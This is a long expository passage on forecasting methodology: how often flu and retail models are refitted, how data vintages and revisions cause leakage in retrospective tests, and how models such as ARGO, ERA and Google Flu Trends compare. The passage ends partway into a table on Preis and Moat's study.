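Averaging the forecasts from a short and a long window is simpler than either method and does not require an estimate of the drift. In the example with the drifting coefficient, the mean squared error was about 0.28 for the 4-week window and about 0.38 for the 104-week window. The plain average of the two estimates has an error of about 0.18, because it is less noisy than the short-window estimate and less out of date than the long-window one. The best window has a lower error, 0.13, but finding it would require knowing how fast the coefficient drifts.

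## Whether every new observation calls for a refit

A forecaster who feeds a new official figure into a model as an input decides separately whether to use it to re-estimate the coefficients. A model can take in every new figure and still go months without a refit, and most of the direct tests find that such a model loses little accuracy.

### New inputs with old coefficients

Suppose a flu model estimates this week's ILI as 0.5 plus 0.8 times last week's figure. When that figure rises from 2.0% to 3.0%, the estimate rises by 0.8 points, from 2.1% to 2.9%, without a refit. The previous estimate of 2.1% was 0.9 points too low, but re-estimating the constant from the latest 104 weeks would raise it, and therefore the next estimate, by only about 0.01 points. An extreme week can have a larger effect through the refit, as in 2012–13, when dozens of LASSO coefficients changed at once.

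Some forecasting software separates adding new data from refitting the model. In Nixtla's Python library MLForecast, one command appends new observations and recalculates inputs such as past values, but leaves the learned parameters unchanged.

How much a forecaster loses by waiting depends on how fast the coefficients drift. Take the coefficient from the discussion of windows, which moves by a random step of variance $Q$ every week. If the program refits every $r$ weeks, the coefficient in use is on average $(r-1)/2$ weeks older than with weekly refitting. This adds

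$$Q\,\frac{r-1}{2}$$

to the mean squared error. The table converts the addition into RMSE, again with a noise variance of 1 and a two-week delay. Each column uses the rate of drift for which the stated window is best.

| Refit every | RMSE increase, fast drift (best window 17 weeks) | RMSE increase, slow drift (best window 104 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 13 weeks | 2.6% | 0.1% |
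| 52 weeks | 11% | 0.3% |

A forecaster who keeps two years of data because the coefficients drift slowly therefore gains little from weekly refits. But this calculation covers only gradual drift. After a sudden break, a model refitted once a year can use the wrong coefficients for most of a year.

### Tests on sales and other business data

Forecasters of single series typically update their models at every review. In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) tested whether this is necessary, using exponential smoothing models on two large data sets of monthly and daily series. Their schedules ranged from updating nothing to choosing the model's form and estimating its parameters again at every review. Schedules in between, which re-estimated certain parameters but did not necessarily reconsider the form, were about as accurate as full updating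 or better, with much less computation. Popular machine learning methods gave similar results. Smoothing models suit such a schedule because their level changes with every observation even when the smoothing rate stays fixed.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, asked the same question about global models, which share one set of parameters across all the series in a data set. Zanotti tested ten models (linear regression, four methods based on decision trees and five neural networks) on daily and weekly data. The daily data are Walmart's sales of individual products in individual stores, and the weekly data come mostly from online shops. Zanotti held back the last year of each data set, moved forward one day or week at a time, and forecast the next 28 days or 13 weeks from each point. Each refit used all the data up to that point.

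| | Daily sales | Weekly sales |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 28,298 | 15,053 |
| Refitting schedules | Every 7 days to once a year | Every week to once a year |
| Point accuracy with rarer refits | Practically unchanged | Unchanged or better |
| Probabilistic accuracy with rarer refits | Steadily worse, by up to 5–6% | Better up to about 4 weeks, then worse |
| Best interval for point forecasts | 3–4 weeks | 8–10 weeks |
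| Best interval for probabilistic forecasts | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Under the once-a-year schedule, the models were never refitted during the test. Even then, point accuracy fell by less than 5% for most models, with CatBoost, a tree method, as the exception. On the daily data, the differences in point accuracy between schedules were not statistically significant. On the weekly data, periodic refitting was significantly better than refitting every week. The best intervals in the last two rows are averages over series and were picked in hindsight.

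The probabilistic forecasts probably worsened more because Zanotti made them with conformal inference, which sets the width of a forecast range from the model's errors on recent data it was not trained on. If the errors grow but the ranges keep their old width, too many outcomes fall outside them, even when the central forecast is still good.

Doubling the interval between refits almost halved the computing time. Monthly refitting often cut it by 75% and a single fit by 90%, although it fell by only about half for the neural networks on the daily data. Zanotti estimates that daily-data forecasts for a retailer of roughly Walmart's size would cost about $750,000 with weekly refits and $250,000 with none. Zanotti refitted the daily-data models at most once a week, so the study does not show whether refitting every day would have helped.

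### Forecasts that keep changing

Refitting can also change a forecast for reasons that have little to do with the latest sales. A shop that orders stock for a given date has to revise the order whenever its forecast for that date changes. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured these changes on the same two data sets and on 2,557 varied daily series from an earlier forecasting competition. For each date, the measure takes an older forecast $f_1$ and the forecast $f_2$ made one period later, and expresses the change as a percentage of their average size:

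$$100 \times \frac{|f_2 - f_1|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(|f_1| + |f_2|)}$$

Zanotti then averages the changes over all the dates that both rounds of forecasts cover. If the forecast for a date goes from 100 to 110 overnight, that date contributes a change of 9.5%. With less frequent refits, the global models' point forecasts were at least as stable, and their accuracy again stayed within 5%. The ranges around the daily forecasts were about equally stable on every schedule. Zanotti recommends refitting every 21 to 30 days for daily data and, usually, up to every 8 weeks for weekly data.

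Stability is useful only alongside accuracy, since a forecast that never changes gets a perfect stability score. A hospital planning its staffing four weeks ahead may want steady forecasts, but stability matters less for nowcasts, because a nowcast issued only once for each week has no earlier version to differ from.

For flu, the more important result in this second study comes from a side comparison with exponential smoothing and ARIMA, two local methods that fit a separate model to each series. Both became steadily less accurate as refits became rarer, though their forecasts also became more stable. Zanotti attributes the global models' robustness to learning from thousands of series at once. Parameters estimated from a single short series are much less precise, so each new observation can improve them more. A national flu regression such as ARGO, with more than a hundred coefficients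 and one target series, is closer to the local methods in this respect.

The decline in exponential smoothing seems to conflict with Spiliotis and Petropoulos's results for the same family. The difference may arise because their intermediate schedules could re-estimate only some parameters, whereas Zanotti refitted a model either completely or not at all.

### Does the result carry over to epidemics?

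Zanotti's findings may not apply to epidemics, which bring new strains and new behavior. Demand was stable in both retail datasets, and Zanotti acknowledges that the findings may not hold where it is not. But a rapid rise in flu is not in itself a reason to refit, because the rise already appears in the model's inputs. Refitting helps when the relation between those inputs and the target has changed.

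Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, tested how refitting frequency affects flu forecasts. They used about twenty years of weekly ILI data from the ten US health regions and a neural network called PatchTST, which forecasts the next four weeks from past ILI. At each refit, they trained it from scratch on all the data up to that point. The table gives the mean squared error.

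| Refit every | Average, 1–4 weeks ahead | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 weeks | 0.439 | 0.129 | 0.722 |
| 100 weeks | 0.427 | 0.131 | 0.698 |
| 50 weeks | 0.424 | 0.130 | 0.695 |
| 10 weeks | 0.422 | 0.130 | 0.684 |

The errors in the first row are identical to those of a PatchTST model that Jafari and colleagues trained only once. Refitting every 10 weeks lowers the average squared error by 4%, or about 2% in RMSE, and refitting every 100 weeks achieves most of that gain. Refitting does not improve one-week-ahead forecasts, for which the latest ILI value already contains most of the useful information.

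This test is better evidence about flu than grocery sales are, but it doesn't cover the problem that made researchers start refitting. PatchTST had no search data, so changes in search habits or in Google's results page could not affect it. Jafari and colleagues also did not try weekly refits, which they thought would take too much computation for this kind of model.

Frequent refitting should be most useful where the coefficients change quickly relative to the noise in the official figures. This probably includes models that use search terms, because the number of searches per case can change within weeks. A short history is another reason to refit often. If a model estimates only an average, the eleventh observation reduces the variance of the estimate by 9%, and the 501st by 0.2%. Constant refitting is therefore easier to justify for a new disease than for seasonal flu with twenty years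 of records. Forecasts several weeks ahead and probabilistic forecasts also seem to benefit more from frequent refitting than a point estimate for the current week does.

Saving computation is much of the argument for refitting less often in retail, but it hardly matters for a model like ARGO, because fitting a LASSO to 104 rows of data is a small calculation. The remaining reason to refit ARGO less often is that new coefficients may add noise to the estimates. There is no reason to refit between official figures, since the training data have not changed.

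### Refitting when the errors or the expected gain justify it

A program can also monitor the model and refit only when something seems wrong. The simplest rule is to refit when recent errors exceed a limit, which Zanotti suggests as a next step for retail. Flu Trends' estimates were too high in almost every week from August 2011, so a rule to refit after ten overestimates in a row would very probably have triggered a refit long before the failure of January 2013.

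If a program refits whenever a forecast error exceeds two standard deviations, chance alone will cause two or three refits a year, assuming weekly forecasts and normally distributed errors. A higher limit makes these unnecessary refits rarer but takes longer to detect a real change. In flu forecasting, detection is also delayed because an error can be measured only when the official figure arrives. A wrong coefficient may also cause too little error in a quiet summer to be noticed before the next epidemic.

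Drift detectors use statistical tests to look for changes in the data or in a model's errors. But a change in the data does not always make a refit worthwhile. In an example from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), prices have changed for studio apartments but not for mansions, so a refit does little for a model that people use to value mansions. The paper therefore proposes comparing the cost of keeping a stale model with the cost of retraining it.

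Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, extend this to the whole period ahead. With $T$ periods and $R$ refits, they minimize

$$\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{error}_t$$

where $\text{error}_t$ is the share of wrong predictions in period $t$. The number $\alpha$ is the cost of one refit divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Their program decides as follows:

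1. It records how well each earlier model performed on each later batch of data.
2. From these records it fits a small regression that predicts a model's error from its training date, the date of use, the gap between them and the measured shift in the data.
3. It uses the regression to calculate a range of total future costs for refitting now and another for keeping the current model.
4. It compares the 95th percentiles of the two ranges and refits if refitting has the lower one.

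The high percentile guards against a bad outcome when the predictions are uncertain, as they usually are with only 10 or 20 earlier models to learn from.

Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many refits can be worthwhile. If training on one more batch never changes the error by more than $L$, the best schedule has at most $T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}$ refits. With $T = 52$ weeks, $L = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the limit is 22 refits. If $\alpha$ is instead above about 2.6, the limit falls below one, so the best schedule has no refits.

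They tested the method on seven classification tasks, including flight delays, wildlife photographs and whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. Averaged over a range of refitting costs, it had the lowest total cost on six. On the electricity data with a low refitting cost ($\alpha = 0.1$), it refitted 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, compared with 5.6 refits and 83% accuracy for a schedule chosen with full knowledge of the future. With a high refitting cost ($\alpha = 0.9$), it almost never refitted, which was nearly ideal. A drift detector refitted once on average in both cases because it doesn't take the refitting cost into account.

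These tasks are not time series forecasts, and their labels do not arrive weeks late and then change. For a small flu regression, $\alpha$ would be close to zero, so the rule would depend mainly on whether the new coefficients are likely to be better. The method seems more useful for large neural networks, which take a lot of computation to refit every week.

### Pretrained models that adapt without a refit

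Since about 2024, forecasters have also been able to use large neural networks trained in advance on many time series from different fields. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines *zero-shot* forecasting as giving such a network the history of a new series and taking its forecast without re-estimating any parameters.

A network with fixed coefficients can adapt to a changed relation between searches and illness. The least-squares formula for a slope, $\sum x_s y_s / \sum x_s^2$, is also fixed, but it gives a new slope whenever the history changes. A network can perform a comparable calculation each time it makes a forecast. If its input includes weeks in which a search index of 40 went with 4.0% ILI, followed by weeks in which 40 went with 2.4%, it can base the next estimate on the newer relation. It cannot do this until the official figures that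 reveal the change are available.

Amazon's Chronos-2 works this way. It has 120 million parameters and accepts up to 8,192 past time steps, along with related series and predictors. Its developers trained it partly on artificial groups of series linked by random formulas, so that it would pick up relations from the history it receives. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) tests the model on influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 31 European countries, using 67 forecast dates from October 2024 to January 2026. It compares the model with the combined forecast of RespiCast, the European hub that collects research teams' predictions. The two were about equally accurate one week ahead, but Chronos-2 was significantly better further ahead, and it improved again when it received all the countries' data together. The comparison is not quite even, because Chronos-2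 dates from 2025 and its earlier forecasts must have been made in hindsight, while the hub's teams worked live.

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 epidemic data sets, 21 of them on COVID-19 and only two on influenza. The pretrained models Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM had the lowest typical errors at every horizon, with the clearest advantage in long-range forecasts. They were less consistent on short series with many zeros, and simpler methods often forecast mosquito-borne diseases better. Panja and colleagues left most settings of the competing models at their defaults, so careful tuning might narrow the gap.

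Jafari and colleagues got a much less favorable result with older Chronos models. Without training on flu data, the best of these had an average squared error of 0.683, against 0.439 for PatchTST trained once on ILI. The gap was small one week ahead (0.151 against 0.129) but wide at four weeks (1.247 against 0.722). The older models forecast one step at a time and feed each forecast back in as an input, so their errors build up. Chronos-2, which Jafari and colleagues did not test, forecasts several weeks at once and can use related series. This may explain why it did best at the horizons where the older models did worst.

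Pretraining does not guarantee a usable forecast either. TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to time series, had a one-week squared error of 10.4 without training on flu data and 0.34 with it. Forecasters can also pretrain a model on other data and then fit it to the series they want to forecast. When Jafari and colleagues pretrained PatchTST on flu hospitalizations before fitting it to ILI, its average squared error fell by 6%, compared with 4% from refitting every 10 weeks.

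## What "all data available at the time" means when data are revised

A weekly refit uses the official figures published so far, some of which CDC will still revise. To reproduce the refit years later, a researcher needs the figures as they stood that week, which today's version of the series does not show.

### A table with two dates

A data vintage is a data set as it stood on a given date. In the invented example below, the final ILI figure is 3.6% every week. Because providers with many ILI patients tend to report late, each week's figure first comes out as 3.0%, then rises to 3.4% and 3.6% in the next two releases.

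| Week described | Release of week 11 | Release of week 12 | Release of week 13 | Release of week 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 11 | | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 12 | | | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 13 | | | | 3.0 |

Each column is a vintage, and each row shows how one week's figure changed across releases. The first reports run down the diagonal. If $y_s^{(v)}$ is the figure for week $s$ in the release of week $v$, a refit in week $t$ can use $y_s^{(t)}$ for weeks $s \le t-1$. A researcher who downloads the series years later gets the final figures, $y_s^{(\infty)}$.

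Suppose this researcher tests the naive forecast for week 11. A forecaster working in week 11 had 3.0% as the latest figure, so the naive forecast was 0.6 points too low. In the downloaded file, the week 10 figure is 3.6%, which nobody had until week 13, so the naive forecast looks perfect. This is leakage, meaning information from after the forecast date gets into the test. Cutting the file off at week 10 does not prevent it, because the week 10 figure includes the later reports.

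*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, uses the term "pseudo real time" for tests that give the model only observations dated up to each forecast but take their values from the latest vintage of the data. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) describes "simulated real-time forecasting", in which the model gets only the version of the data that existed on each date, and the researcher scores its estimates against the revised figures.

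Economists worked on this problem well before flu researchers did. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia that has one vintage for every three months since November 1965, most of it typed in from old government publications. US output was first reported to have grown at an annual rate of 5.2% in the first quarter of 1977. The estimate for that quarter was 9.6% after a revision in late 1980 and 5.0% as of 2000. Some of these changes reflect new definitions and methods as well as late data.

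ILI figures settle sooner, but *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends* (2019) reports that the first figure can still change by up to 25% and that revisions can continue for 40 weeks. The figure can rise or fall because ILI is reported as a percentage, and late reports add to both the total number of patients and the number with ILI.

Epidemic researchers now have their own archives. The COVIDcast database, which Reinhart and colleagues (2021) describe in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, records when the tests or doctor's visits behind each observation took place and when the number was issued.

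### Fresh figures beside settled ones

Using archived vintages makes a test realistic, but it does not improve the live estimate. The latest three figures in the week 14 release are 3.6%, 3.4% and 3.0%, so flu seems to be falling although it is steady.

A model might estimate ILI from the previous week's figure alone, with one slope and no intercept. A refit in week 14 on the latest 104 weeks uses 102 pairs of settled figures and only two pairs that contain an incomplete one. The slope is 0.998, so the nowcast is 0.998 × 3.0 = 3.0%, but the settled figure will be 3.6%. Refitting every week never removes this error, because almost all the training figures in each release are settled, while the input to the formula is new.

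The remedy is to train on figures of the same age as the one the model will use:

$$\text{usual refit:}\quad y_s^{(t)} = b\,y_{s-1}^{(t)} + e_s \qquad\qquad \text{same-age refit:}\quad y_s^{(\infty)} = b\,y_{s-1}^{(s)} + e_s$$

In the second version, the predictor is always a first report (3.0%) and the target is always a settled figure (3.6%). The slope is 1.2 and the nowcast is 1.2 × 3.0 = 3.6%, which is correct. The delay is longer, however, because a week can enter the training data only when its figure has settled, which takes two more weeks in this example.

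First reports and settled figures also need different coefficients when revisions have no consistent direction. Suppose settled ILI has a variance of 1.0 and the first report adds a random error with a variance of 0.25. The best slope for first reports is then 1.0/1.25 = 0.8 times the best slope for settled figures. A model fitted to settled figures therefore gives the newest figure, which is a first report, 25% too much weight.

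Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting*, measured how much data revisions matter when forecasting US economic growth. They estimated each quarter's growth from monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales, refitting the model every quarter from 1990 to 1997. They then compared the estimates with the growth figures as they stood in January 1999.

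| Predictors in the training data | Target in the training data | RMSE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| As they stood in each past quarter | First release | 1.40 |
| As they stood in each past quarter | Latest vintage at each refit | 1.62 |
| Latest vintage at each refit | Latest vintage at each refit | 1.71 |
| January 1999 figures | January 1999 figures | 1.86 |

The third row shows the usual practice of professional forecasters, which is also how a weekly flu refit works. Its error is 22% larger than the first row's. The last row, the test with leakage, has the largest error, so leakage does not always make a model look more accurate. With only 32 quarters, the exact gaps are uncertain.

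Koenig and colleagues prefer the first release as the target even for someone who wants to predict the final figure. They argue that later revisions are unpredictable, so including them only adds noise to the training data. Their own tests mostly support this assumption for economic output. It fails in the flu example, because revision raises every figure by 0.6 points. Training on first reports for both predictor and target would give a slope of 1.0 and a nowcast of 3.0%, which would match the next first report exactly but be 0.6 points below the settled figure. A flu forecaster should therefore check whether past revisions had a pattern before choosing first releases as the target.

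The length of the training window also affects how much of its data is still provisional. In ARGO's 104-week window, nearly all the data are settled. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, used archived vintages and refitted their models for every prediction date on the latest 21 days. Some of their predictors came from medical insurance claims, which can change substantially for several weeks, so much of the data in such a short window is still provisional. The training data are therefore closer in age to the newest inputs, but also less reliable.

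McDonald and colleagues used vintages for all their data except Google searches about loss of smell or taste. For these they used final values with no delay, although in 2020 the series came out at least a week late. They argue that the delay was avoidable and that Google had no reason to revise the values. Still, this was the predictor that helped most clearly when cases were rising, and a forecaster at the time would not have had its newest week of data.

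### Estimating the revisions themselves

A forecaster can also correct the recent figures before using them. If first reports have usually been five sixths of the settled figure, the forecaster raises a report of 3.0% to 3.6%. This is nowcasting in the narrower sense of completing figures that have already been published.

Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, call this step "backcasting". They use the current and earlier releases to estimate a range of likely final values for the weeks already reported, then forecast from each possible set of values. The forecast therefore includes the uncertainty about last week's flu. CDC ranked their system the most accurate of 14 in its 2015–16 forecasting comparison, but the system combined many methods, so the ranking does not show how much backcasting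 contributed.

In *Back2Future*, Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021) tested the idea on COVID-19, where revisions were larger. They tracked 20 predictors and deaths in the 50 US states. For the median signal, the first value was off by 32% on average, and the predictors took about four weeks to settle. Their neural network learns from past revisions to adjust the forecasts of another model, treating that model as a black box. It improved leading COVID-19 models by about 7 to 11%. Larger revisions did not always go with worse forecasts, and one model did better when revisions were larger. They consider flu data much less noisy and more regular, so the gain for flu could well be smaller.

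Any such correction needs a record of past vintages and a pattern that repeats. A model can learn to expect delays from slow paperwork, and McDonald and colleagues found the revisions to insurance claims fairly systematic. Reported COVID-19 cases, by contrast, were subject to one-off corrections that give a model little to learn from. For example, a health department might clear a backlog in one day, which produced a spike, and the team at Johns Hopkins University that compiled the counts would later try to spread those cases over the days they belonged to.

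### Search data that differ from day to day

Predictors can change too. Google Trends gives search volumes on a scale from 0 to 100, and Google keeps rescaling the numbers and updating its algorithms, so requests for the same past weeks can return different values on different days. The values never become final, and a researcher can recover an earlier version only if someone saved it.

Weekly refitting can correct for some of these changes. If a new download multiplies a search term's whole history by the same factor, the logarithm in ARGO's formula turns that factor into an added constant, which the refit absorbs in the intercept. In a fixed model, the new scale would shift the flu estimate even if flu had not changed. Refitting cannot absorb changes that differ from week to week.

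To see how much these changes matter, Yang and colleagues downloaded data for the same search terms on 25 different days in April 2015. They used each download to produce a full set of estimates for late September 2014 to late March 2015.

| Model | Average RMSE over 25 downloads | Standard deviation of RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.226 | 0.013 |
| 2014 search model | 0.306 | 0.029 |
| Autoregression on three past weeks | 0.332 | 0 |

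The autoregression uses no search data, so it gives the same result whichever download is used. Yang and colleagues call ARGO three times as stable as the 2014 model, which is about right for the mean absolute error, but the ratio for the RMSE is 2.2. They attribute the stability to the past ILI values, which keep the estimate steady when the search data change. Even with a less favorable download, ARGO would usually have beaten the autoregression, since the gap between the averages is eight times ARGO's standard deviation.

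But all 25 downloads date from after the test period. Each covers the whole season on one scale, whereas a forecaster working live would have used a new download each week. The test therefore measures how much the results depend on the day of the download, not what ARGO would have estimated during the season. Other digital predictors can be far less stable. In the COVID-19 data of Kamarthi and colleagues, the first values of digital indicators were off by 108% on average, though a few extreme series probably account for much of that.

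### What ARES and ARGO did about revisions

Santillana and colleagues say they trained ARES, their model based on doctors' electronic records, on revised CDC data, which "was probably available a week or two later". They accepted this because every model they built, including the baselines, had the same advantage, and because their earlier work had shown that it made little difference. They concede that the comparison with Google Flu Trends may not be strictly fair, since its historical estimates did not have that advantage.

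They cite the ARGO paper as earlier evidence. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.986 with CDC's final series when the training data were revised and 0.985 when they were not. But correlation is as weak a test here as it was for Flu Trends, and the rest of the ARGO check is more informative.

Yang and colleagues collected CDC's archived weekly releases and repeated all their estimates for March 2009 to July 2015. For each week, they trained every model on the figures available then, and they scored the estimates against the final figures. They report errors as a share of the naive forecast's error, and by that measure ARGO seems to *improve* with the poorer data, from 0.608 to 0.565. The reason is that the naive forecast gets worse. Multiplying the ratios by the naive forecast's own error gives the RMSE in percentage points of ILI:

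| Model | Trained on final figures | Trained on figures available at the time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.212 | 0.218 | +3% |
| 2014 search model | 0.318 | 0.345 | +8% |
| Autoregression on three past weeks | 0.333 | 0.371 | +11% |
| Naive forecast | 0.348 | 0.385 | +11% |

ARGO's accuracy barely changes, as Yang and colleagues say. Models that depend entirely on recent official figures lose more accuracy. Official figures affect the 2014 model only through its coefficients, so its 8% increase in error must come from refitting on data still subject to revision, apart from any chance variation in the choice of penalty.

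Leakage also reversed one ranking. The 2014 model had a slightly larger mean absolute error than the naive forecast with final figures (0.211 against 0.201 points), but a smaller one with the figures available at the time (0.218 against 0.252). The leak helped the naive forecast more than the model, so a researcher using final data would have underrated the model.

ARGO's RMSE changed more in some single seasons than over the whole period. In the mild season of 2011–12 it rose by about 22%, from 0.13 to 0.16 points, while in 2012–13 it fell by 8%. The check is also incomplete, because CDC's archive covers only week 40 of each year to week 20 of the next, and Yang and colleagues filled the gaps with final figures. This hardly matters in an ordinary summer, but in 2009 the gap covered almost half the weeks they count as the swine flu outbreak.

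The result may not apply to ARES. Over its test period, ARES had a national RMSE of 0.10 points, half of ARGO's. CDC's first figures were off by 0.15 points in Farrow's test of 2011 to 2016. The two numbers come from somewhat different periods and versions of the series, but they suggest that last week's revised figure contained information that mattered at ARES's level of accuracy. Most of the ARES results are regional, and regional figures can change a lot. Farrow and colleagues (2017) note in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* that, for the third week of 2015, CDC first reported 6.2% for the region that includes New York, then 5.6%, and finally 5.0%.

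### An 11% lead over live forecasts

In 2026, Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their AI system ERA had produced better COVID-19 forecasts than CDC's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many research teams. ERA uses language models and a search procedure to write forecasting programs. For the 2024–25 season, its forecasts of hospital admissions had an average weighted interval score of 25.9, 11% lower than the ensemble's 29.1. The score penalizes forecast ranges for being wide and for missing the outcome, so lower is better.

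The ensemble's forecasts came during the season, when recent admissions figures were still incomplete. ERA's forecasts came later and used the consolidated figures. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained the forecasts and sorted 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest figure available at the time later changed.

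| Later change in the last available figure | Share of cases | ERA's error relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The two were tied where revisions hardly changed the figures, but ERA seemed to be 31% better where revisions changed them most. Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for 20% of ERA's total advantage, and forecasts dated 28 December 2024, during the holidays, accounted for 28%. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains nearly all of ERA's lead.

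The evidence for this is strong but indirect, because Bracher and Funk compared groups of existing forecasts and did not rerun ERA's program on archived data. Without the most heavily revised cases, a lead of 7% remains. Smaller revisions may explain that lead too, as the tie in the first row suggests, but weeks with stable figures could also differ in other ways that make an advantage harder to gain. They do not dismiss the method. A revised version of the system submitted its forecasts live in 2025–26 and came first for all three diseases in the comparison.

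### Three viruses in New Zealand

In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Plank, Young and colleagues (2026) kept the 15 weekly updates they received during the 2025 winter, so they did not need to reconstruct vintages. Each week they fitted a smooth trend to the newest data for SARS-CoV-2, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). They later compared these estimates with a fit to the complete season.

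For SARS-CoV-2, the case count for the latest week usually rose in the following update. In late July, the live estimates showed the epidemic declining faster than it was, much like the false decline in the table of vintages. Plank and colleagues refitted the model to the final data, cut off at the same dates, to separate the effect of revisions from the ordinary difficulty of judging the most recent part of a trend. The refit confirmed that the unrevised counts had pulled the live estimates down.

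SARS-CoV-2 hospital admissions had the opposite bias. The health agency added some admissions late, but it also removed others when it decided that COVID-19 hadn't caused the hospital stay. The figure for a single day could change many times, and the live estimates were too high in most weeks. Influenza and RSV admissions changed at most once for any date, and their live estimates were closer to the final ones. Live and final estimates differed most near the peaks, when the model still projected growth.

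The contrast is mostly between reporting systems. The SARS-CoV-2 data were national, while the influenza and RSV data came from four Auckland hospitals in a special surveillance program. Influenza data from another system could be as unstable as the SARS-CoV-2 data. Stable data also did not guarantee accurate forecasts. For forecasts up to 28 days ahead, influenza had the worst average score and SARS-CoV-2 cases had the best, even though the case data changed more. Small daily numbers probably made influenza harder to predict.

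Plank and colleagues could not correct for revisions in 2025, because they had only the final data for earlier seasons. With the 15 saved updates, they can now estimate how likely each final count is, given the current count and its age.

### Where the ARGO result carries over

In ARGO's check on national US flu figures from 2009 to 2015, a model that combined searches with a year of past ILI did about as well on the data available at the time as on final data. Revisions to the national series were small compared with the differences between the models, and every refitted model in the comparison used the same data. *Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models*, a study of German economic output, similarly found that using final instead of real-time data changed the forecasts but had little effect on the models' relative performance. *Forecasting with a Real-Time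 Data Set for Macroeconomists* found that the data vintage mattered for some questions, such as how many past values to include in a model, but not for others.

This result is less reassuring for smaller areas, where a few late providers can change the figure. Lu and colleagues could not repeat the check for US states because they had no unrevised state data. The result is also less reassuring for models that rely mainly on last week's figure, as the 11% increase for the simple autoregression shows. The same is true for new diseases or new reporting systems, where revisions are larger and there are no past revisions to learn from.

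A model that is given revised data has an unfair advantage over forecasts that other people made live, because those forecasters had only the unrevised data. Revisions alone can produce an advantage of 11%. The same caution applies to a claim that a nowcast is more accurate than CDC's first published figure, if the nowcasting model took its recent ILI values from the final series.

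## What the epidemic studies found

Researchers who refit their flu models every week report much smaller errors than those of Google Flu Trends. But the models in the four main studies also had more or better data, and none of the studies compared its model with a copy whose coefficients stayed fixed. The studies therefore don't show how much of the accuracy came from refitting.

### Gains over Flu Trends

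Santillana and colleagues ran their 100-term LASSO on the weeks from March 2009 to May 2013 and compared its estimates with those Flu Trends had made at the time. Errors are in percentage points of ILI.

| Period | RMSE, 2014 model | RMSE, Flu Trends | Correlation, 2014 model | Correlation, Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First swine flu wave, March to August 2009 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.887 | 0.290 |
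| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.961 | 0.916 |
| December 2009 to September 2012 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.978 | 0.912 |
| 2012–13 season | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.919 | 0.927 |

The model was closer than Flu Trends to the official figure in 17 of the 18 weeks of the first wave, all 21 weeks of the second and every week of 2012–13. The official peak of the second wave was 7.7%, which the model estimated at 8.0% and Flu Trends at 4.3%. For the quiet period in between, Santillana and colleagues report that the model was closer in 126 of 176 weeks, but that period has only 144 weeks, so the count probably includes the 2012–13 season. Without that season, the model was closer in 94 of 144 weeks, or 65%.

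Flu Trends was easy to beat in 2012–13, and Santillana and colleagues did not compare their 2014 model with the naive forecast. Yang and colleagues later calculated that the naive forecast had an RMSE of 0.50 points that season, against 0.9 for the 2014 model. During swine flu, the 2014 model did better than the naive forecast, with an RMSE of about 0.46 over the two waves combined, against 0.60.

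The 2014 model made three changes to Flu Trends at once. Each search term got its own coefficient, the LASSO chose the terms, and the program re-estimated everything weekly. No version of the model has only one or two of these changes, but the first swine flu wave gives a hint about which ones mattered. Because of the two-week delay, the training data included no outbreak weeks when the virus began to spread in late April 2009. Even in early August, only about 12 of the nearly 290 training weeks came from the outbreak. The weekly updates had therefore added little data about it, yet the model's error was a quarter of Flu Trends'. Separate coefficients and newer training data (Google's ended in March 2007) probably explain most of that gain.

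Yang and colleagues also reran the 2014 method with a two-year window, and its RMSE for 2012–13 fell from 0.9 to 0.54. This drop would be expected if old data had kept the coefficients from adapting. However, the rerun also used a newer list of search terms and a delay of one week instead of two.

### Comparisons in which every model is refitted

Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, asked whether the finished Flu Trends estimates could improve a forecast based on past flu levels. Their baseline was an ARIMA model. Each week, their program chose the model's structure again and re-estimated it on a sliding window. The second model differed only in adding the current Flu Trends estimate as a predictor. The test covered 194 weeks from January 2010 to September 2013.

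| Training data | Median error, past flu only | Median error, with Flu Trends | Reduction in mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
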